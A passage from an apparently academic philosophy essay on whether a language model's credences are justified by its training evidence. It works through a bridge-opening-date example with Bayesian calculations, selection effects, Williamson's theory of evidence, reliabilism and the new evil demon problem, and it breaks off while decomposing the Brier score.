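Lewis notes that training can also change someone's inductive method. Karl, for example, may or may not have learned to beware of hasty generalisation. Where we don't know these effects, Lewis recommends idealising them away and applying the principle less strictly. This complication matters more for a language model than for Karl, because the same weight adjustments record the documents' content and shape how the model generalises from it. That makes these effects very hard to separate from the evidence.

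### What three documents support

How strongly do the documents about the bridge support 1974? Suppose that only two years are possible, 1974 and 1979, and that before any evidence comes in each has a probability of 0.5. This starting credence is the *prior*. Suppose also that each document is right 80% of the time, and that one which gets the year wrong gives the other year. A document giving 1974 is then four times as likely to appear if the bridge opened in 1974 (0.8) as if it opened in 1979 (0.2). Bayes' theorem, the rule behind conditionalization, tells us to multiply the prior odds by this ratio:

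$$\frac{P(1974 \mid \text{documents})}{P(1979 \mid \text{documents})} = \frac{P(1974)}{P(1979)} \times \frac{P(\text{documents} \mid 1974)}{P(\text{documents} \mid 1979)}$$

The prior odds are 1 to 1. If the three writers worked independently, each document multiplies the odds by 4, so the final odds are 64 to 1 and *e* is 64/65, or about 0.985. "Independently" here means that, given the true year, whether one writer got it right is no evidence about whether another did.

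Now suppose that two of the writers copied the third. Once the third had written 1974, the other two would have written it whether or not it was true, so each copy multiplies the odds by 1. Only the original changes the odds, and *e* is 0.8. Real cases often fall in between. If each of the two later writers had a 50% chance of copying the original and otherwise checked for herself, each later document multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. The odds are then 4 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 9 to 1, and *e* is 0.9.

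Suppose instead that someone assembled the training data by searching a huge pool for documents that give 1974 and kept only three of them. A pool that size would have contained three such documents whichever year was correct, so finding them in the training data is equally likely on both hypotheses. The odds stay at 1 to 1, and *e* is 0.5. The three documents are no evidence for 1974, even if their writers worked independently and were right 80% of the time.

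This is a *selection effect*, and its size depends on the pool, even if the selected text is identical word for word. With only ten independent documents to search, the curator would almost certainly find at least three that gave 1974 if that was the right year, but would have only a 32% chance of doing so if it wasn't, so *e* is about 0.76. With thirty documents, *e* drops to 0.51. If she kept *every* document that gave 1974, and only three of the ten did, then the other seven gave 1979 and *e* is 1/257, or about 0.004.

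How the data was selected is part of the evidence. A model that assigns 0.95 credence to the date 1974 is slightly too cautious if its three documents were independent, overconfident if two were copies, and badly overconfident if someone filtered them. Selection can also strengthen support. If a curator checks each document against a reliable official record and keeps only those that agree, even one remaining document supports its date about as strongly as the record does.

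But the figure of 0.5 is right for someone who knows about the filter. Feldman and Conee's principle concerns the evidence that the believer has, which doesn't include the filter if the model has no sign of one. An outside assessor can therefore say both that the documents, given how they were selected, support nothing, and that the model responded sensibly to the information it had about them. Whether it should have suspected a filter is a separate question.

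Models can take account of copying when a prompt describes it. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models 500 invented scenarios in which sources disagreed. For Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, the share of answers that agreed with a report changed by 2 percentage points when the report was repeated, and by 5.7 points when a second speaker passed on the same observation. It changed by another 58.7 points when the second speaker reported an observation of her own instead. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, this last change was 75 points. This is roughly the pattern that follows from the bridge calculation.

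Other kinds of evidence had less consistent effects. In one test, two sources disagreed, and one had been right in seven of its eight earlier reports while the other had been right in four. Swapping the two track records completely reversed GPT-6 Sol's choices but had no effect on Qwen3.8-27B's, even though Qwen3.8-27B could identify the better source 99.5% of the time. A model can evidently recognise a relevant fact about its sources and still not use it. Setting out the evidence in an organised record and adding an explicit rule for weighing it partly corrected this in two models, raising the effect of the swap from under 5 points to about 65.

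Pretraining is less favourable to good use of the evidence, because it comes with no such rule and often no description of who copied whom. Each copy can lead the algorithm to raise the probability of "1974", whether or not its writer checked anything. How often a fact appears correlates strongly with how well models recall it, as one would expect if recall depends largely on repetition. The correlation doesn't show that models ignore copying altogether, since widely repeated facts also tend to have more independent sources.

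### What is a trained model's evidence?

So far we have treated the three documents as the model's evidence, but that could mean several things. The evidence could be the claim in the documents that the bridge opened in 1974, the fact that three documents contain this claim, whatever trace of them remains in the weights, or only the text in the current prompt.

The claims made in the training documents are a poor candidate for the model's evidence. If its evidence included the claim that a bridge opened in 1974, that evidence would entail that the bridge opened then, and the model should be certain of it. If another document gave the date as 1979, the model's evidence would be contradictory.

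Timothy Williamson's theory excludes false assertions for a more general reason. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), he holds that a person's evidence is exactly what she knows. Nobody can know something false, so no falsehood is evidence. Kelly (2025), in *The New Evil Demon Problem and the Nature of Evidence*, considers this the best theory of evidence so far. It fits the way scientists and lawyers talk, since they cite facts such as that the oceans are warming or that the defendant's DNA was on the weapon. Nobody directly observes either fact, and a whole jury can share the second as evidence, which is hard to explain if evidence consists of private experiences.

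Evidence can be misleading even if it can't be false. In Kelly's example, a fair coin happens to land heads fifty times in a row. Someone who watches this has true evidence that strongly supports the false claim that the coin is biased, and it is rational for her to believe that claim. The bridge model might be in a similar position. "The bridge opened in 1974" is false, so it can't be evidence on Williamson's theory, but the Bayesian calculation used "three documents say that it opened in 1974", which is true.

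Judging credences by the evidence also suits the way models learn. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) describes language models as products of induction from particular pieces of text, which yields a vast number of probabilistic laws about which tokens follow which. The evidence for such a law is that certain words did follow certain others. But the same evidence supports different claims to different degrees. Suppose three documents that copy one another date a bridge to 1974. They are decent evidence that the next document will give the same date, particularly if its writer is likely to copy them too, but they are no better evidence about the bridge than one document would be. A model could therefore follow its evidence about text very well and still be overconfident about the bridge.

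On Williamson's theory, however, the model has this evidence only if it knows that its documents gave 1974, and it may not. It might still be disposed to answer "1974" without any record of how many documents there were or who wrote them. Kelly raises the same difficulty about people. In his 2000 book, Williamson says that someone misled by appearances still has evidence, because she knows how things appear. Kelly replies, as John Pollock and Joseph Cruz had observed in 1999, that people rarely form beliefs about how things appear to them and usually just form beliefs about the things themselves.

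Kelly imagines two deceived people whose beliefs about the world follow the appearances equally closely. Only one of them also forms beliefs about the appearances. Williamson's theory seems to imply that only she has evidence for her beliefs about the world, though the other person is surely no less rational. Kelly doesn't think the case is decisive, since one could deny that knowing something requires believing it. He reports that Williamson has since changed his position and now says that a deceived person's beliefs are not supported by her evidence, and that we think well of those beliefs because good habits of mind produced them in bad circumstances.

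If evidence is knowledge, the evidence standard partly depends on truth. Suppose the bridge model learned the year 1974 from three mistaken documents, a second model learned 1979 in exactly the same way from three accurate ones, and neither retains any record of its sources. If models can know things at all, the second model presumably knows when the bridge opened, so it has that fact as evidence, while the first has no evidence about the date. Yet the models handled their data identically and differ only in whether their documents were true. The evidence standard can therefore no longer assess how a model used its data separately from whether the data was right.

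Kelly's own solution is to count some experiences as evidence, along with known facts. He thinks the pain of a headache itself justifies his belief that he has one, although a pain isn't a piece of information. A deceived person can therefore have enough evidence to believe something rationally without having enough to know it. This view is more plausible, and it keeps the evidence standard separate from the truth standard. But it leaves open what plays the role of experience in a language model. Training documents don't seem to fit, because the model no longer has access to them when the user asks about the bridge, whereas a headache is still present when it justifies the belief.

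### Forgotten evidence

People also lose their evidence. In Alvin Goldman's 1999 example, Sally reads in the science section of the *New York Times* that broccoli is good for her. A year later she still believes it but has forgotten where she read it. Her belief seems as justified as ever, even though the article is no longer part of her evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory* lists this problem alongside forgotten defeat, in which someone forgets a reason to doubt what she believes. A model that had trained on a correction to the bridge documents but retained only the original mistake would be a case of forgotten defeat.

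Evidentialists can reply that Sally has other evidence now. The claim comes to her vividly and with confidence, and she has good reason to trust her memory in general. Feldman and Conee leave open whether a person's evidence includes things she isn't thinking of but could recall with some prompting, a description that would fit a language model almost literally. Goldman answers with a case in which Sally instead read about broccoli in a disreputable publication and forgot that she had. She would now have the same vivid memory, the same confidence and the same trust in her memory, yet her belief seems much worse. Similarly, a model might give the same probability to a date it absorbed from an encyclopedia and a date it absorbed from a joke website. If one of those beliefs is better than the other, that is because of how the model acquired them.

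Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, says that a model trained on text can inherit the effects of past testimony and correction, but once training is fixed, a new discrepancy can't affect its output unless a live source of information brings it in. In his example, a laboratory that uses a calibrated instrument to report "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" has logs and standards that could expose a mistake. A model working from text alone may produce the same sentence because such numbers are typical of such reports. Its sentence could also be right, but it has no comparable way to find out if it's wrong.

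In 1986, Gilbert Harman drew a more permissive lesson from forgetting. He argued that people generally can't keep track of their original reasons and shouldn't try, because doing so would clutter their minds. If they had to give up every belief whose justification they had forgotten, they would lose most of their beliefs. Harman concluded that people should give up a belief only when they come to believe that their reasons for it were no good. This is sensible advice about which beliefs to keep, but it is too generous as a standard for a language model. It permits both the answer 1974 and the answer 1979, which came from a lucky quirk, because neither model has any reason to think that its answer came from a bad source.

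We could try to avoid these problems by counting only the prompt as evidence, which testers can see in full, but a model given only a question would then have no evidence about anything. Its confidence that Paris is in France would be as unsupported as a guess about the ducks. That is about as implausible as saying that Sally has no justification for any belief whose source she has forgotten.

A distinction in Richard Swinburne's *Evidence* (2011) makes the choice less pressing. Synchronic justification is having good grounds at the time one holds a belief, while diachronic justification also takes in what happened earlier. If we want to know whether training turned the three documents into a reasonable credence, we should take the model's evidence to be the fact that those documents gave the year as 1974, along with how they came to be there. If we want to know whether the model answered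 a particular user reasonably, we should count the prompt and whatever the model retains from training. The historical assessment departs from Feldman and Conee, who count only present evidence. The departure seems worthwhile, because without it we couldn't say that the model that learned 1974 handled its documents better than the one with the quirk.

### Where does the prior come from?

The bridge calculation began with a prior of 0.5, which did not come from the documents. If a believer starts at 0.1 instead, perhaps because few bridges of this design date from before 1977, three independent documents raise her credence to 0.88. If she starts at 0.01, they raise it only to 0.39. More evidence reduces this difference. Ten independent documents would raise her credence from 0.01 to above 0.9999, but ten copies of one document would raise it only to 0.04. Priors therefore matter most for claims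 with few independent sources, which presumably include many of the obscure facts that people ask chatbots about.

The list of possible answers matters too. Suppose the bridge could have opened in any of a hundred years, all equally likely beforehand, and that mistaken writers pick one of the other ninety-nine at random. One document giving 1974 still supports a credence of 0.8 in that year. Three independent ones now support a credence of about 0.999998, because three writers would rarely pick the same wrong year by chance. If the mistakes have a common cause, such as an announced opening date that slipped, the figure is much lower. So even with the same documents, each right 80% of the time, what the data supports depends heavily on which answers are possible and how the mistakes arise.

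Philosophers disagree about whether a body of evidence supports exactly one credence. Those who think it does defend *uniqueness*, and their opponents are *permissivists*. Defenders of uniqueness worry that if the same evidence allows both 0.39 and 0.88, which one a person holds is arbitrary, and she has no clear reason to trust her own number over the other. Permissivists can answer that nobody has produced a rule for finding the one correct prior. The obvious rule is to treat all possibilities equally, which works for odd and even numbers of ducks. For the bridge, however, it gives 1974 a prior of 0.5 if we list two years and 0.01 if we list a hundred. Permissivism seems the safer assumption here, at least for claims like this one, because an assessor who needed the uniquely correct prior would be unable to mark a model.

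One alternative is to let the model supply its own prior. Even before a network has seen any data, its design and training algorithm make it more likely to generalise in some ways than in others. These *learning biases* combine with the data to produce the network's credences, much as a Bayesian's prior combines with evidence. Every learner needs some such bias, because any finite set of documents can be continued in endlessly many ways. One could then say that a network's data supports whatever a learner with the same biases would conclude from it.

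If every feature of how a network learns counts as part of its prior, then its prior and data support every credence it ends up with, which makes criticism too easy to escape. The quirk that produced 1979 would be one more reasonable learning bias. Feldman and Conee's paranoid man could likewise defend himself by saying that he started with a high prior for being spied on. A network's biases also directly concern sequences of tokens, and a preference for simple patterns in text isn't obviously a view about when bridges open. Learning biases can explain why a model reached a credence, but they justify it only if a reasonable learner could have them.

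This returns us to Lewis's inductive method and his advice not to apply it too strictly. An assessor can allow a range of priors and ask whether a model's credence fits any of them. If she allows any prior from 0.1 to 0.9 for 1974, three independent documents support a credence between 0.88 and 0.998. Models with credences of 0.9 and 0.98 both pass. A model whose quirk leaves it with a credence of 0.05 fails, because it would have needed a prior of about 0.0008, and nothing it learned about bridges justified a prior that low.

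## Are beliefs justified when a deceiver controls the evidence?

According to Goldman's *process reliabilism* (1979), a belief is justified when it comes from a process that mostly yields true beliefs. This explains two things that trouble evidentialists. Fitting the evidence matters because following good evidence usually leads to the truth. Sally's forgotten source still counts because reading a careful newspaper and remembering the facts in it also usually leads to the truth, even if she can't recall where she read them.

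### Judging the process

*The New Evil Demon Problem*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, divides Goldman's condition into two parts. The process that produced the belief must be reliable in the kind of environment where the belief arose, and the believer must not have another reliable process available that would have led her to drop the belief. A model with a search tool would fail the second part if it said the bridge opened in 1974 without searching, when a search would have found the official record of the opening in 1979.

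Reliability is a matter of averages. Suppose a model's training data covers many bridges, and the documents give the right opening year for a share *h* of them. Where the documents are right, the model's answer is right with probability *a*. Where they are wrong, its answer is right with probability *b*. Overall, the share of its answers that are right is

$$r = ha + (1-h)b$$

If *h* is 0.95, *a* is 0.98 and *b* is 0.01, then *r* is about 0.93. The belief that our bridge opened in 1974 is one of the 7% that are false, so it does badly by the truth standard. A reliabilist counts it as justified anyway, because it came from a process that is right 93% of the time. She gives the opposite verdict on the model that answered 1979 because of a quirk, assuming that the quirk gives wrong years for most other bridges. (Goldman wrote about beliefs, which a person either has or lacks. For credences,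 one could replace *r* with the average Brier score of the process.)

Reliabilists therefore agree with evidentialists about the bridge. They part company when most of the documents are wrong.

### The deceived twin

In *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40*, Graham describes two women whose minds are exactly alike. Norma is walking in a park and sees it accurately. Vicki is floating in a vat of nutrients, where a supercomputer feeds her the same experiences. She thinks she is walking in a park, but nearly everything she believes about her surroundings is false, and she has no way to detect the deception.

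Stewart Cohen came up with this problem as a graduate student at the University of Arizona. He published it with Keith Lehrer in 1983 and developed it on his own in 1984. Philosophers call it the *new evil demon problem*, after the demon that Descartes imagined and that Herrmann and Levinstein compared to an AI developer. Descartes asked how we can know that we aren't the demon's victims. Cohen and Lehrer took for granted that we aren't, and asked about someone who is. Their argument runs as follows:

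1. Norma's beliefs about her surroundings are justified.
2. Vicki's beliefs are as justified as Norma's.
3. The processes that produce Vicki's beliefs are unreliable.
4. So a belief can be justified even though an unreliable process produced it.

The conclusion contradicts reliabilism, and the second premise is the one people find compelling. The bridge example helps show why. A deceiver who falsified every document would set *h* to zero and leave *a* and *b* unchanged. The model's reliability would fall from 93% to 1%, even though it would treat its documents exactly as before. It seems wrong to rate a believer lower because of a change entirely outside her.

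John Pollock and Joseph Cruz concluded from such cases that reliability has nothing to do with justification, but the argument shows at most that a process needn't be reliable where the believer is. It might still need to be reliable somewhere, and most of the replies are attempts to specify where.

### Reliable where?

In 1986 Goldman proposed that whether a belief is justified depends on whether the process that produced it is reliable in *normal worlds*, which are possible worlds that fit our general beliefs about the actual one. We believe that eyesight is usually accurate, so it is accurate in normal worlds, and Vicki's beliefs are justified. Goldman abandoned this theory two years later, partly because of an example he credited to Cohen, in which the inhabitants of another world detect clairvoyance waves as accurately as we detect light. Their beliefs seem as justified as ours, but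 clairvoyance doesn't work in normal worlds, so the theory implies that they aren't. Graham adds that our general beliefs probably contain a contradiction. If they do, no world fits them all, and the theory implies that nobody's beliefs are justified.

In *Reliabilism and intellectual virtue*, Sosa (1991) made justification relative to an environment. Vicki's way of forming beliefs is good relative to our surroundings but bad relative to hers. He later called a belief *apt-justified* if it comes from an ability that is reliable in the believer's own world, and *adroit-justified* if it comes from one that is reliable in ours. Vicki's beliefs are only adroit-justified, while the clairvoyants' beliefs are only apt-justified.

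This sorts the two cases neatly, but a clairvoyant put in a vat would have neither kind of justification, even though he is in the same position as Vicki. Graham also points out that "our world" means the world of whoever is speaking. So we are right to call Vicki's beliefs adroit-justified, but she would be wrong to say the same about herself, because her abilities are not reliable in her world. Graham finds this hard to accept, and it does seem odd that Vicki's beliefs are justified only when someone outside the vat describes them.

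In 2002, Juan Comesaña tried to get both of Sosa's verdicts without giving "justified" two meanings. On his *indexical reliabilism*, a belief is justified when the process that produced it is *actually* reliable, and what "actually" refers to depends on context, as with "here". Vicki's beliefs are justified if it refers to the speaker's world, but not if it refers to the world under discussion. He thought the argument against reliabilism seems to work only because we switch between these readings.

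Ball and Blome-Tillmann reply in *Indexical Reliabilism and the New Evil Demon* that the theory of language Comesaña borrowed from Robert Stalnaker can't supply both readings. In that theory, a sentence with a shifting word can convey either of two propositions. The first is what the sentence expresses in the speaker's own world. The second is true at a given world just when the sentence, spoken there, would be true. The two propositions can differ in truth value at other worlds, but by definition they agree at the speaker's own world, where Comesaña needs one to be true and the other false. He could say that "actually" is simply ambiguous, but he presented his view as a way to avoid ambiguity.

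Ball and Blome-Tillmann also consider Mr Anderson, the hero of *The Matrix*, who escapes from his vat and thinks back to the beliefs he had inside it. Those beliefs seem as justified as the ones he has now. Letting the meaning of "justified" vary between possible worlds can't explain this, because he has been in the same world throughout. Such cases are ordinary for language models, since a developer can test a model in a simulated office full of forged memos one day and deploy it in a real office the next.

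Their last complaint is the most important here. If a belief is justified, it is presumably permissible to hold it. But on Comesaña's view, someone who calls Vicki's beliefs justified and someone who denies it may disagree no more than two people who say "I'm hungry" and "I'm full." If so, we can't use his view to work out what Vicki should believe.

In *A New Response to the New Evil Demon Problem*, Baysan (2017) keeps Goldman's theory unchanged and denies that Vicki's processes are unreliable. He treats reliability as a disposition, like fragility, that a thing can have without ever showing it. A vase is still fragile if a sorcerer casts a spell to protect it whenever someone hits it. Likewise, a process can be disposed to produce true beliefs but fail every time because a demon interferes.

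Madison (2021), in *Reliabilists Should Still Fear the Demon*, replies that a disposition shows itself only in the right circumstances, which have to be specified. Specifying circumstances without a demon means picking a favourable world, as Goldman did in 1986. A glass's fragility also presumably lies in its structure, whereas Norma and Vicki are alike inside and still differ in how often they are right. Madison adds that reliabilism had a simple account of why justification is worth having, which was that justified beliefs are likely to be true. Baysan loses this account if justified beliefs can all be false all the time. The reply seems right to the extent that *r* depends on *h*, and no fact about the believer fixes *h*.

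But a demon can't make every process unreliable. Grundmann points out in *New Lessons from Old Demons* that Vicki is still right about what her own experiences are like, and that a valid deduction from true premises gives a true conclusion in any world. He calls a method of inference *conditionally reliable* if true inputs mostly lead to true outputs. Vicki could even form beliefs about the park that a reliabilist would count as justified. She would note that she seems to see a tree, accept a philosophical proof that experience is always reliable, and infer that there is a tree. The proof would be mistaken, but it could come from a faculty that is usually right. Few people reason like this, and Grundmann concedes that reliabilists can't fully explain why a victim who simply trusts her senses seems justified. He suggests that she might at least be justified in *believing* that her beliefs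 are justified.

Tyler Burge chooses the circumstances less arbitrarily than Goldman or Sosa does. For him, the normal conditions for a perceptual state are the ones that explain how it came to represent what it does. Human sight developed among trees and faces, and the aliens' clairvoyance developed among clairvoyance waves. Both can still justify beliefs after the perceiver is kidnapped, no matter who is describing the case.

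It isn't obvious why reliability at home should count for anything in the vat. Graham compares such reliability to Scottish banknotes, which would buy coffee in Glasgow but not in New Jersey. His own answer appeals to functions. The function of a heart is to pump blood, because hearts exist today as a result of earlier hearts pumping blood. A heart beating normally in a surgeon's dish is still working as it should, though it pumps no blood. If human perception has the function of producing mostly true beliefs, then perceiving properly depends on what led to true beliefs when perception acquired that function. Vicki's perception still meets that standard.

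Graham therefore distinguishes grades of warrant, his word for justification in a broad sense. A perceptual belief has the lowest grade if it comes from properly working perception, the next if the surroundings are also normal, and a higher one if it is also true as a result. Norma's beliefs typically have all three grades, while Vicki's have only the lowest.

This is the most convincing of the reliabilist replies, because it credits Vicki with something real and explains how that relates to truth. But it also implies, as Graham accepts, that a creature whose senses were unreliable even in the conditions that shaped them has no warrant, however carefully it follows its experiences. If a demon had always controlled our own world, our beliefs would be unjustified too. Most people who found Cohen's argument persuasive will reject that.

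### Justified, or only excused?

Some reliabilists deny that Vicki's beliefs are justified. Sosa called this the "heroic" response, and Graham lists Thomas Senor, Jack Lyons and Sanford Goldberg among its defenders, though Goldberg has since changed his mind. On their view, the purpose of justification is to lead to truth, and Vicki's beliefs had no chance of being true. They usually grant that she is rational.

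Cohen thinks this overlooks the fact that justification is normative. He argues that a person whose belief is appropriate to her evidence isn't responsible for circumstances she can't know about. But people can break a norm without being responsible for it. In *Radical Externalism*, Srinivasan (2020) describes a driver who backs carefully out of his drive and kills a neighbour's dog. He has an excuse, but he wasn't justified in killing the dog. Timothy Williamson and Clayton Littlejohn draw the same distinction for beliefs. They hold that only beliefs that amount to knowledge are justified, so Vicki's false beliefs are at best blameless. Ball and Blome-Tillmann also prefer this kind of answer.

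A version of this view has an odd consequence for credences. If a person's evidence is what she knows, as Williamson holds, then Norma has evidence that Vicki lacks. Silins points out that if confidence should match evidence, Norma ought to be more confident that she has hands than Vicki ought to be, even though neither woman can tell which of them she is.

In 1988, Goldman tried to accommodate both sides by distinguishing two kinds of justification. A belief is *strongly justified* if it comes from a reliable process, and *weakly justified* if it comes from an unreliable one but the believer is blameless, because she doesn't think the process is unreliable and has no way to find out. Laurence BonJour objected that the original intuition was that Vicki is *as* justified as we are, and Goldman had given her a different kind of justification from ours. One could fix this by calling every blameless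 belief weakly justified, so that Norma and Vicki both have weak justification and only Norma also has strong justification.

Robert Audi's work brings out a problem with this repair. A man brainwashed into a belief may be blameless too, yet Vicki's beliefs are better than his. Sosa describes a victim whose demons choose his beliefs by rolling dice, so he believes there is a black lump of coal in front of him while he experiences a white snowball. We needn't blame him, but his beliefs aren't responding to anything.

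An excuse theorist faces the same problem, because both men have an excuse. She can reply, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, that we should excuse a competent adult's false belief only if the adult reached it rationally. That would separate Vicki from the others, but only by using rationality as the test, so the excuse view would then include much of the evidence standard under another name.

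Excuses help even less with language models, because few people would blame one. If blamelessness were enough for justification, a model that learned 1974 from three documents would be justified, but so would one that got 1979 from a quirk and one whose engineer wrote a year directly into its weights. Whatever is good about the first model's credence must therefore lie in how that model responded to its documents.

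### When other people are the deceivers

Brains in vats are hypothetical, but many people grow up among others who teach them falsehoods. Srinivasan describes Radha, a woman in rural India whose husband regularly beats her. Radha believes that she deserves it. Her parents, elders and friends agree, she has never heard anyone say otherwise, and she has thought hard about the question. Srinivasan thinks that Radha's belief is plainly excusable but unjustified, because a patriarchal illusion has cut her off from the moral facts. Yet Radha seems to be in the same position as Vicki. Both believe what seems true to them and do as well as we would in their place. Anyone who uses Vicki's case against reliabilism therefore has to explain why Radha's case doesn't support it.

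Srinivasan gives another case in which reliability seems to be enough for justification. Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent, goes to dinner at a friend's house and comes away convinced that her friend's father is racist. He is, and she picked up on subtle cues, but she can't name anything he did. Her belief seems justified. BonJour argued that a reliable clairvoyant with no evidence for his powers would not be justified, but Srinivasan finds no relevant difference between the clairvoyant and Nour.

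She suggests that we judge people differently under "bad ideology", by which she means widespread false beliefs that sustain a system of oppression and are sustained by it. In such cases we care less about whether someone has done her best and more about whether the system has distorted her access to the truth.

Endre Begby is more favourable to people surrounded by bad information. His book *Prejudice* (2021) challenges the assumption that a prejudiced person must have reasoned badly. *The Epistemology of Prejudice Acquisition*, a chapter of that book, argues that someone can rationally arrive at a prejudiced belief through ordinary induction and trust in testimony. Given the information around them, some people may hold the beliefs they should. In Cardiff University's *Prejudiced Belief*, Begby writes that many prejudiced beliefs are probably unjustified, as are many other beliefs, but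 that the concept of prejudice does not rule out support from evidence.

According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Prejudice*, Begby describes how such beliefs can also become "inoculated" against contrary evidence. Suppose a child's family warns her that outsiders will deny what she has learned, whether or not it is true. If she trusts the warning, she should consider a denial equally likely either way, so by Bayes' theorem hearing one shouldn't change her credence. If what she learned is false, she can keep believing it even while reasoning well.

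One possible difference between Radha and Vicki is that Vicki's computer controls all her experience, while Radha's community controls only what people tell her. Radha's own pain might be evidence that something is wrong. Srinivasan partly anticipates this, since in her example the illusion has also shaped Radha's feelings of shame and remorse. Another possible difference is that calling Radha's belief justified sounds like approving of it. Srinivasan mentions a woman who wrongly believes that she deserves the last slice of cake, because her friends and family all say so and she agrees on reflection. Srinivasan expects her opponents to be much readier to call this belief justified.

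She takes this contrast to support her diagnosis, but the two cases differ in reliability as well as harm. Friends and family are presumably right about cake most of the time, so the woman's belief may be a rare mistake from a reliable source, which a reliabilist would also count as justified. A fairer comparison would be a family that is *always* wrong about who deserves what, but only in trivial matters. If we still felt that a daughter who trusted them was justified, the harm in Radha's case would be affecting our judgement more than the unreliability.

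Several philosophers reject Srinivasan's conclusion. Johnson King (2022), in *Radical internalism*, agrees with her that pernicious ideology distorts people's evidence, but doesn't think this supports the view that justification depends on facts outside the mind. Pettigrew (2021) also argues against her. Schwarz, discussing the same cases, thinks "justified" has more than one sense, including one in which every true belief is justified.

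Radha and Vicki seem to handle their evidence in the same way. Srinivasan and Begby could both accept that Radha's belief fits what she was taught and that her teachers were badly wrong. They would then disagree about which of these facts the word "justified" should express. We need the first fact to judge whether Radha reasons well and the second to change her village. Someone assessing a language model can likewise report both how well its beliefs fit its training data and how accurate that data is.

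A model trained on ordinary text is in some ways more like Radha than like Vicki. Many of the people who wrote the falsehoods in that text believed them, and they also wrote much that was true. Unlike Radha, a model typically also learns from text by people who disagree with those writers.

### What is a model's normal environment?

If reliability in normal conditions is what matters, we need to know which conditions are normal for a model. They could be the text it trained on, the tasks it received feedback on, or the conversations it has with users. Graham thinks trial-and-error learning can create functions, just as natural selection can. If so, we can choose among these by asking what each disposition did that led the learning process to keep it, and in what conditions it did so.

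A purely pretrained model has the disposition to answer 1974 because that disposition helped to predict text, as Hofweber and colleagues also concluded. The standard the model meets when it gives this answer concerns prediction, so on Graham's account its belief lacks even the lowest grade of warrant. Later training that mostly rewards correct answers changes this, and the model's normal environment then resembles the tasks on which it received those rewards.

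The timing of the deception also matters. Suppose a model learned from honest documents, received rewards for correct answers, and now reads a forged record in a prompt. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which a woman lives normally for thirty years and a demon starts deceiving her the day after her birthday. Few people would say that her beliefs became unjustified overnight, and Graham's account implies that they did not. Now suppose the deceiver wrote the model's entire training corpus and decided which answers to reward, so that the model never had an honest period. On Graham's account, this model's beliefs have no warrant. Someone who thinks that only the believer's perspective matters would treat the two models alike if they were now in the same internal state.

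Most real cases are somewhere in between, with a few false documents in a large and mostly decent corpus. A model can meet the three mistaken documents at any point in pretraining, including before it has learned to make much use of documents. So unlike the woman, who met bad evidence only after her birthday, the model may not have acquired its general habits of learning in fair conditions first.

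The demon changes Vicki's experiences but leaves her faculties alone, which is why it seems unfair to mark her down. Training data can change a model's faculties as well as its evidence, because it shapes how the model generalises. If a deceiver fills a corpus with pages containing mistakes copied from one another, and training rewards the model for predicting them, the model may learn to treat repeated claims as reliable. It would then handle honestly written documents worse too. In terms of the bridge example, the deceiver would have lowered both *a* and *h*. So we need to check whether a model with false beliefs has sound methods before we treat it as an innocent victim.

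### Which process?

Reliabilists also have to say which process they are assessing, but every belief comes from many processes. Norma's belief that there is an oak in front of her comes from perception, from vision, from vision in daylight, and from looking at that oak on that afternoon, all of which may have different success rates. Philosophers call this the *generality problem*.

The problem is easy to state for a model. Suppose a developer pretrains a model on a large corpus and then fine-tunes it on documents about bridges, three of which give 1974 for ours. An auditor checks samples of what the model learned and gets these (invented) results:

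| Process | Beliefs checked | True | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of this model's training | 10,000 | 9,300 | 93% |
| The round of fine-tuning on bridges | 200 | 90 | 45% |
| Learning opening years in that round | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Learning this year from these three documents | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Each row correctly describes how the model came to believe that the bridge opened in 1974. The belief looks justified in the top row and unjustified in the others.

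Sosa warns against defining the process too narrowly or too broadly. If the process is so specific that it yields only one belief, it is perfectly reliable when that belief is true and perfectly unreliable when it is false, so reliabilism becomes the truth standard again, as in the bottom row. If the process is as broad as "perception", it covers good and bad beliefs alike. "Training on text" is broader than anything in the table, since it includes training on gibberish. Even in the top row, a date from an encyclopedia gets the same mark as a date from a joke website, although one reason to look at a belief's history was to tell those apart.

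Srinivasan faces the same difficulty. She imagines a man who believes that his wife is submissive and treats her accordingly, which makes her submissive. His method is reliable if it is to follow patriarchal ideology on matters where the ideology makes itself true, but not if it is to follow patriarchal ideology in general.

Madison distinguishes this question of *what* has to be reliable from the questions of *where* it has to be reliable, which the demon case raises, and *when*. The question of when also matters for models, because a model whose training gave it mostly true beliefs about office-holders in January may have fewer true ones by December.

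In 1998 the evidentialists Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed the generality problem against reliabilism. The process that produces a belief can be described in many ways, some of which make it look more reliable than others, and critics maintain that reliabilists have no principled way to choose among them. Developers are better placed than philosophers of perception in one respect, because they know where one stage of training ends and the next begins and, at least for small models, can repeat a stage with different documents and count the results. They can use those results to estimate how reliable the process is under each description, but they still have to decide which description to use.

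The sensible choice depends on what the assessor can do about the answer. A developer deciding whether to undo the fine-tuning should look at the second row. A user who knows only the model's name, not how it learned about bridges, has to use something like the first. But then the same belief can be justified for one assessor and not for another, which is close to what Ball and Blome-Tillmann disliked in indexical reliabilism. It seems better to report the process along with its success rate than to insist on a single verdict. Evidentialism doesn't avoid the problem, since an evidentialist has to make a similar choice about priors.

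Measuring only the believer's part of the process might avoid the need to choose an environment, but on its own this test is too easy to pass. Grundmann's conditional reliability is roughly such a measure. In the bridge example, it corresponds to *a*, the chance that the model's answer is right when its documents are. A deceiver who only falsified the documents would not change *a*, so the measure gives a model in Vicki's position the credit she seems to deserve. But a model that repeats whatever it reads also scores perfectly, because it is right whenever its documents are, even if it believes the joke website as readily as the encyclopedia.

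## How can fit to the evidence be measured?

An assessor who wants to fault a model for believing a joke website as readily as an encyclopedia has to compare the model's credence in each claim with how well its documents support that claim. Herrmann and Levinstein thought this too hard to test. But some tests don't require the assessor to work out how well the documents support a claim, and in others the assessor writes the evidence and so has a good idea of what it supports.

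### Splitting the Brier score

Suppose for now that we know *e*, the evidential support for a claim. The Brier score, which is the squared gap between the credence *c* and the truth value *v*, then splits into three terms:

$$(c-v)^2 = (c-e)^2 + (e-v)^2 + 2(c-e)(e-v)$$

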